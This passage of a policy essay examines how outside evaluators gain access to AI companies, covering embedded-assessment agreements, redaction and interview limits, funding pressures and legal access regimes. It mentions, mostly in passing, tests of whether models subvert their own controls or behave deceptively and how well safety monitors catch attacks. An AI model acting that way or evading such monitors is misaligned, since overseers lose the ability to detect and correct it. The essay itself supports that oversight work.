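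Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

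These replies only partly contradict the anonymous sources. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI can also control a good deal without approving the full text, because the details it considers confidential may be the ones a reader needs to judge a risk.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September: independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but it isn't binding. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed the same month includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

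### The agreements of October and November

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the main terms. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

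OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and the nonprofit lab Transluce published some of their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Goodfire, which studies models' internal computations, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

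| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | Misbehaviour in one training run; a planned test of monitoring | Quality of selected alignment tests | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs |
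| Duration | Under way by 15 October; no end date reported | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks from early December | Not reported |
| Access | Most internal systems; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Agreed models, code, data and training results | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their written reasoning; selected tests and transcripts | Model internals, through Goodfire's platform |
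| Redaction rights | Narrow categories; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR | Approved staff; limits on publishing what they say | Not reported | None in the published terms | Not reported |
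| Payment | METR planned to use its own funds | Not reported | Not reported | None; OpenAI covers computing and provides workspace | Not reported |

Anthropic's terms for METR are much broader than OpenAI's for any of its four assessors, but they are largely untested. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, but it had begun that work in August, and Anthropic still had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had used this right and whether the findings depended significantly on what it had removed. A later report will have to show whether "narrowly defined" redactions remove much less evidence.

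### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Many safety researchers thought the November pilot fell well short of this, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two really seemed able to talk to employees.

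Transluce supports the critics on this point. It got access that outside evaluators don't usually have, but described it as "not comparable" to an employee's. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the footnote is OpenAI's own.

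OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It and Transluce already intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the pilot didn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because the pilot was a six-week look at selected tests, though such a look can still be worth doing.

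### Who gets in

Both companies choose their own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who will work on its premises, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used this power to exclude a critic, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it had.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after this review, which gives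 SecureBio a reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic in it.

A company needs some way to vet people before it shows them its most sensitive systems. METR, for example, had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' skill and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

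These are good arguments for vetting evaluators, but the company under evaluation doesn't have to do the vetting. A university or an independent body could check a researcher's competence and security arrangements, much as Longpre and colleagues proposed for researchers who want protection from account bans.

The small number of qualified evaluators is another problem. METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff and now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Any blind spot METR has may affect its reports on both companies. Yet barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would make the companies harder to compare.

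### Which questions they can ask

The OpenAI assessments all concern how models behave and whether the company can detect or correct bad behaviour. Apollo, for instance, will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. A scholar might also want to know why OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue in June, or whether managers delayed a fix because of a product launch. The published assessments don't address those questions. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which covers incidents and practices, comes much closer.

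An advantage of Apollo's four narrow claims is that evidence could disprove them more easily than a broad claim such as "OpenAI is safe". Within its chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

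Transluce has a useful safeguard against a gradual narrowing of its work. It can ask for more access as it goes, and although OpenAI decides whether to grant it, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused three requests for records of one incident, for example, readers could see that, and a regulator would know which records to ask for, even though the refusals wouldn't prove that the records were damaging.

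### Interviews and dismissals

Employees can tell an evaluator which records exist and which are misleading. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

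Who chooses the interviewees can greatly affect what an evaluator learns. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in a department know about a problem. If an evaluator picks ten of them at random, she has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one who knows. If managers pick the ten, they could leave out all 20, either deliberately or because they consider other people more relevant. Allowing the evaluator to suggest names helps only if she knows whom to suggest.

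Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo would need to find a log or ask OpenAI to confirm it. The rule has some merit, since the engineer might be mistaken and OpenAI's confirmation would be stronger evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but the public might never learn what the engineer said.

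These restrictions look more serious after OpenAI fired three employees in October who had worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (CNBC, 2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

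Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator a document the evaluator needs. An outsider would need the messages, the policy and evidence of how OpenAI had treated similar violations by people who hadn't spoken to evaluators to find out what happened.

The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. He had just lost his job, so he is hardly neutral. But if he is even partly right, evaluators should be slower to treat silence from OpenAI's staff as a sign that nothing is wrong.

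### Who pays

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview what would happen to an auditor who published an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Anthropic seems to share the concern, since it says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic is paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, for its work because it considers the work urgent and there is no settled system for funding evaluators. In the long term, Anthropic would like the money to come from pooled or government sources. Accenture can survive the loss of one client more easily than a small nonprofit could, but it still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

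Refusing payment removes only part of the problem. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI, but OpenAI is paying for the computing power that the assessment needs. OpenAI could therefore limit an expensive test without changing the report. METR, which took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, has a stronger financial position. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before mid-August, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

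Goodfire's position is less clear. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence. Even so, a company that OpenAI might want to buy isn't an ideal auditor of OpenAI, so readers should probably treat Goodfire's work as outside technical help rather than an audit.

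### The fear of losing access

An evaluator who takes no money may still withhold criticism because she wants to be given access again. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

METR has been unusually open about how the terms of access affected its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report* covered four companies, and METR tried not to invite salient comparisons of their capabilities or safety. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently at any time, that it had set a "relatively high bar" for disputing redactions, and that it had refrained from some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions despite these pressures.

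A company's right to withdraw silently from an assessment could distort the public record even if every published report were accurate. Suppose ten companies agree to assessments and four would do badly. If two of those four withdraw before publication, the public will see two bad results out of eight, or 25 percent, when the true figure is 40 percent. A simple remedy is to announce each assessment at the start, as OpenAI and its assessors did in November, so that people can at least notice a missing report.

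Evaluators still publish unwelcome findings. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator who fears losing access has a reason to soften criticism but not to invent it, so readers can take its criticism of a company more seriously than similar praise.

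### Research without access

A scholar who stays outside avoids these pressures, but she still depends on companies to publish documents and sell her access to their models, and she has to find a funder.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members don't take money from large technology companies, surveyed its members for *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026). Of the independent AI researchers surveyed, 72 percent cited a lack of transparency from AI developers as a major barrier to their work. The survey also found that 55 percent of the researchers surveyed said their personal safety was getting worse. The coalition describes aggressive subpoenas from large AI companies to small nonprofits, cuts in US government funding, and researchers who face the threat of deportation.

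The coalition's announcement of the results doesn't give the number of respondents, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. If 25 AI researchers answered, 72 percent would be 18 people, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 54 to 90 percent. With 250 respondents, the interval would be about 66 to 78 percent. People who join a coalition that campaigns for access to data are also more likely than other scholars to need such data or to resent not having it. The survey is good evidence that the barrier matters to the coalition's members, but it can't show how many AI governance scholars face it.

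The coalition also argues that funders with close ties to Silicon Valley are moving money from work on present harms, such as biased decisions and disinformation, to work on speculative future threats. Its members compete for that money, so they have a financial interest in making this argument. Still, METR's growing budget and the subjects of OpenAI's four assessments are consistent with it. A scholar who studies discrimination in hiring may therefore be free to publish but lack the funding and company records to study it on a large scale.

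One clear advantage of outside research is that the company doesn't decide whether it is published. Gao and colleagues didn't need permission from the developers of 14 models to publish their hiring audit, and a critic can repeat it. An embedded evaluator can see far more, but she usually can't invite a rival team to check what she saw.

### When policymakers can use the findings

Access makes research more useful to policymakers when their decisions depend on what happens inside a company. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that the danger depends on a company's procedures too, such as whether its monitors cover every place a model runs. A legislator deciding whether to regulate companies' internal use of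 AI would learn more from evidence about those procedures than from another test of a public chatbot.

However, Apollo has an interest in the answer because it wants to be an embedded evaluator. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also recognises that access alone isn't enough, warning that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

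Policymakers also need to know how far they can rely on a finding when the evidence is secret. Anthropic says evaluators should see the sensitive material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. It compares them to the permanent examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the current arrangements look better than they are. Bank examiners have legal powers and don't need the bank's permission to stay. They also work with established accounting rules, while evaluators have no comparable standards for measuring whether an AI model might escape human control.

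Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for evaluators to just "verify" companies' claims, because there are no settled methods and companies don't make structured claims that anyone could test cleanly. If researchers still disagree about what counts as good evidence, they need to see the evidence. Trusting an expert's verdict makes more sense in a field where experts already agree on how to reach one.

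Some redactions do little harm. Suppose an evaluator reports that a company's monitor missed 12 of 200 simulated attacks, and the company removes the instructions for carrying out the attacks. A policymaker can still use the result if the report explains how the evaluator chose the attacks and how difficult they were. She could also ask for the same test at another company. If the company removes the test results and the report says only that the monitor is "adequate", she can't compare it with other monitors or tell whether another evaluator would agree.

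Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish results about such models. Suppose it finds that OpenAI's tests catch 95 percent of deceptive behaviour in a released model and 60 percent in an internal one. It could publish only the first figure. Transluce can say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, so readers might know that something important was missing without knowing whether it was good or bad news. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and could act on the 60 percent figure, but scholars and legislators wouldn't see it.

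## How could scholars get access that companies do not control?

OpenAI can stop Transluce from publishing what it finds about internal models because OpenAI granted the access. A scholar would be freer if someone other than the developer decided what she could see. Some arrangements would do that, but most of the newest ones serve either government institutes or auditors hired by a developer.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who qualifies | What it opens | Who pays | Who may publish |
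|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's researcher programme | The developer | Researchers it selects | Mostly credit for the public service | The developer | The scholar, within the developer's terms |
| Independently run programme (a proposal) | An outside body | Researchers who meet its criteria | Whatever developers agree, or the law requires them, to supply | Unsettled | The scholar |
| Public computing | A funding agency | Mostly academics | Chips on which to run open-weight models | Mainly taxpayers | The scholar |
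| Digital Services Act (EU law on online services) | A national regulator | Members of research organisations | Data from the largest online platforms | The scholar funds her study; the platform supplies the data | The scholar, who has to publish |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The developer | Qualified outside evaluators | Models, including versions with fewer safeguards | The developer gives free access | The evaluator, after a limited delay |
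| FRONTIER Act (a US bill) | The government licenses auditors; the developer hires one | Licensed organisations | Unredacted safety records | The developer | The auditor reports to the government |
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer | Government staff | Models before release | British taxpayers | The institute |

### Programmes that developers run

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), written for the Mozilla Foundation, examined access at OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection. It concluded that developers can use their control over access to favour research that suits their priorities or threatens their business less. Some companies let outsiders test models before release, but mainly for risks the company already cared about. None shared information about how people used its models. Researchers often couldn't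 get the base version of a model, which is the version before the developer trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Companies can vet outsiders and relax restrictions for them when they want to. Hurel and colleagues describe OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme from February 2026 that checks cybersecurity researchers' identities and then gives them more permissive models. It covers only cybersecurity, so it wouldn't help someone studying hiring.

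A research API would extend this idea to other subjects. Approved researchers would use a separate service with functions that ordinary customers don't get, such as word probabilities, fixed versions of old models and a signal showing whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. The developer could switch on only the functions each project needs. A hiring audit, for example, might need a fixed version and the filter signal but not fine-tuning.

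A company can also withdraw access entirely. In 2021 Twitter gave academics free access to its full archive of public posts, then ended it in 2023 after Elon Musk bought the company. Projects that depended on the archive had to stop or raise a lot of money.

### An independent gatekeeper

Harrington and Vermeulen therefore recommend that policymakers create an independently mediated access programme. It is the last of their eight recommendations and the only one addressed to policymakers rather than industry.

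In such a programme, a scholar would apply to an outside body, which would check her competence, security arrangements and research question. The developer could object that a request would expose a trade secret, but the body would decide whether to accept the objection. It could also check her draft for confidential details, so the company she was studying would not need to.

An independent body isn't much use if it can't make the company supply good data. In 2018 academics set up Social Science One to give researchers access to Facebook data. Foundations funded it instead of Facebook, the academics were to choose the projects, and Facebook had no right to approve papers. But the first large dataset didn't arrive until 2020, partly because of concerns about privacy law. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that the data didn't match a report Facebook had published. Facebook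 had mistakenly left about half of its American users out of the data.

The intermediary chose the researchers independently but still gave them seriously flawed data. A programme for AI would need staff who could check records at the source and the power to demand those records.

### Sending questions to the data

A developer may refuse to hand over conversations or internal records because it can't control what happens to the copies. It can instead keep the data in a secure setting and let a scholar send in a program to analyze it. She writes the program using made-up data in the same format. After someone checks the program, it runs on the real data inside the setting, and only the results leave.

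The results can still reveal secrets. Suppose she asks how many of 101 users discussed suicide, then asks the same question about 100 of them. If the answers are 8 and 7, she has learned something very private about the missing person. Differential privacy, a mathematical method that Hurel and colleagues include among their safeguards, prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. For a count in which each person appears at most once, the standard deviation of the noise is commonly

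SD = √2 / ε

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, the noise is typically about 14, which hides any one person but hardly affects a count of 5,000. If a scholar could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, the noise would shrink to about 1.4. The system therefore has to limit how many questions she can ask, which is awkward if she doesn't yet know what she is looking for.

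OpenMined, a nonprofit, builds software that lets outside researchers analyze a company's data without receiving copies of it. Researchers used the software to study the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion in a trial for the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content online. The trial was a useful test of the technology, but the companies had volunteered, and in the software's usual workflow the owner of the data approves each analysis. Companies would lose that control only if an outside body approved the analyses and the law required companies to run them.

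Such a setting suits questions with numerical answers, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. It is much worse for finding out why something happened. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned that "PHASEONE" was an agent by reading more of the record, and they couldn't have learned this from a table of totals.

### Public computing

Governments can also give academics computing power, which requires no cooperation from a developer. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to chips, data and other tools from public agencies and companies. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 AI chips.

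An award of 10,000 chip-hours would be enough to run a 16-chip model for 625 hours, or about 26 days. That is enough time for many audits of the largest open-weight models. A computer scientist could also use it to compare white-box methods on models that anyone can inspect. But no amount of public computing would give her access to Claude's weights or OpenAI's incident records.

### What the EU code requires

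The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives outside evaluators more access than most voluntary programmes do. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its access rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it, in addition to running its own tests. It can skip the independent tests only if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. A public call that stays open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search. Evaluators need relevant expertise and suitable information security, and must protect commercial secrets.

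After releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company chooses the evaluators but must publish its criteria. It can't train on their tests without permission or retaliate against them if they follow the code's rules. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days after learning of them.

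A university team could qualify, and the limit on delays is better for scholars than a right to redact whatever the company considers confidential. But the code leaves a lot to the developer. Hurel and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. An "adequate number" of evaluators is similarly vague. The rules also concern the assessment of systemic risks, so a company could reasonably refuse an ordinary hiring audit.

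### A legal right to data

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a better approach, though it wasn't written mainly for AI. Article 40 lets "vetted researchers" get non-public data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Harrington and Vermeulen note that the law could also cover AI models built into these services.

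Suppose a researcher at a Spanish university wants to know how often the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing gave people wrong election dates.

1. She reads the overview that Microsoft has to publish of the data it can supply, and writes an application describing the data, her research question and how she will protect any personal information.
2. She applies through a Commission portal. The Irish regulator makes the decision, because Microsoft has its European base there. She can ask the Spanish regulator for an initial assessment, but its view doesn't bind the Irish one.
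3. The Irish regulator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed her funding and can keep the data secure. The project has to need the data and concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections, or the measures against it. She also has to promise to publish the results free of charge.
4. The regulator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves her application, it sends Microsoft a formal request that sets the deadline and the method of access, which may be a secure setting.
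5. Microsoft has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create significant risks to the service's security or to confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide. The two sides may also try mediation.
6. Microsoft provides the data, and she carries out and publishes the study.

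Steps 4 and 5 can take nearly five months even without mediation, so the chatbot may have changed several times by the time she gets the data. But under this procedure, unlike any of the developers' programmes, a company can't refuse merely because it dislikes the question.

Scholars could also use the right to get some evidence about a company's conduct. The Commission's examples of data that researchers can request include the results of tests that a platform ran on new features before launch. A scholar might therefore learn that a company had tested a more flattering chatbot and found that people used it for longer, but would probably not learn what the managers said about it.

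The procedure opened only on 29 October 2025, so researchers have had little time to publish work that uses it. Enforcement of a related right to publicly visible data gives some idea of how platforms behave. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get such data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

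The law would still leave out many AI governance scholars, including unaffiliated authors, who don't belong to a research organisation. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that the definition of a research organisation may also exclude groups that do advocacy. Two such groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, asked Microsoft in early 2024 for data on public use of its Copilot chatbot. The law covers an AI company only if it runs a designated service. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold for designation, but even designating that feature wouldn't give scholars access to records from the training of an unreleased model.

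### American audit bills

American lawmakers have concentrated on auditors. In July 2026, six members of Congress from both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which sets duties according to a developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). As introduced, the bill would require two kinds of audit.

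The first would apply to frontier developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each year they would have to hire a third-party auditor to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. The auditor and the developer couldn't hold financial interests in each other, though the developer could pay for the audit.

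Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, not just whether they had followed their own rules. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says these organisations would have access to unredacted material, and PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a secondary summary, says they would carry out assessments at least every six months.

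To get a licence, an auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if a model it had verified lacked adequate safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This would discourage auditors from approving models carelessly, but it might also encourage them to fill reports with minor warnings to protect themselves. Developers would still choose which licensed auditor to hire, so auditors would have some reason to please them.

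The assessments would cover only catastrophic risk, so auditors wouldn't use their access to study harms such as discrimination in hiring. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The bill would help scholars mainly by improving the public record. Large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and justify any material change publicly within 30 days. Scholars could then score developers' promises more easily, but they couldn't see the unredacted reports or request other records.

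The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no further action in its entries up to September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top OpenAI executive supported the bill's third-party reviews. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stronger state laws survive, but the full text was not yet public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, though Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought it unclear what form the party's AI policy would take. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors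 will have to reintroduce it.

State lawmakers have also considered AI audits, in Illinois with SB 315 and in California with SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, which the California Assembly passed that year, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register could help scholars identify auditors, but neither California bill would have given scholars a right to see what the auditors saw.

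### How Britain lost access for a few weeks

Government institutes can lose access too. The UK AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, gets models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. The institute's director told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

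The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold further models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. But the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy was new or officials hadn't applied it consistently.

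Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future, but on 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain had regained access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the lobbying that preceded this. The institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon among other models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

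The institute had staff, money and a good record, but its agreements gave it no way to insist on seeing Mythos 5.1. Ministers could negotiate on its behalf, which they are unlikely to do for a doctoral student. A British law requiring access would have strengthened the institute's position, but it might not have been enough if the US government had formally banned the transfer, because the companies would then have had to break one country's law or the other's.

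### Security, secrets and staff time

Developers have a real security concern. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues cite this leak in their framework, which rates several kinds of access by how much each adds to various security risks. They rate reading a model's weights as high for theft and changing them as high for manipulation of the model.

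They also give ordinary queries a high rating for jailbreaks. Anyone with a paid account can already send such queries, so letting vetted scholars do the same adds very little danger. A company should compare a scholar's access with what the public has, not with no access.

For deeper access, Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening, secure settings that prevent exports, logs of each session and credentials that expire automatically. Blocking exports would have made the LLaMA leak much harder. These measures are sensible, but the evidence for the study's ratings is limited. The ratings draw on published research, reported incidents and expert consultation, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the study, and people from frontier labs took part in its workshops, so it may give more weight to the dangers developers worry about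 than to the dangers of too little scrutiny.

Technical controls can't stop a scholar from remembering a trade secret. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that protect intellectual property, including non-compete clauses. A narrow clause against copying a company's methods seems fair, but a broad one could drive away doctoral students who may later want to work in the industry. These students often have the skills to do the research.

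If evaluators had to destroy the data afterwards, as has also been suggested, critics could not check the published result. An independent body could instead keep a sealed copy of the data, along with the scholar's code, and let a second researcher repeat the analysis under the same security rules.

The objection about staff time is harder to answer because most of these safeguards create work. Suppose 100 projects a year each take six days of a developer's time to prepare records, answer questions and check results. At 220 working days a year, that comes to fewer than three full-time employees. OpenAI can easily afford that, but a startup with 20 staff can't, so a legal duty should probably apply only to large companies, as the FRONTIER Act's would. Even at a large company, the few people who understand the logs of a recent incident may also be the ones trying to prevent another incident.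 A regulator could reasonably allow a delay during an emergency, as long as the company preserved the records.

Hurel and colleagues designed their framework for people who test models. It covers queries, weights, system settings, training and test data, tools and computing infrastructure, but it has no category for emails, incident notes, board papers or records of public use. These records need different safeguards, such as removing employees' names and protecting legal advice. Governance scholars would have to develop that part of the framework with regulators and the companies' own staff before anyone could open the records safely.
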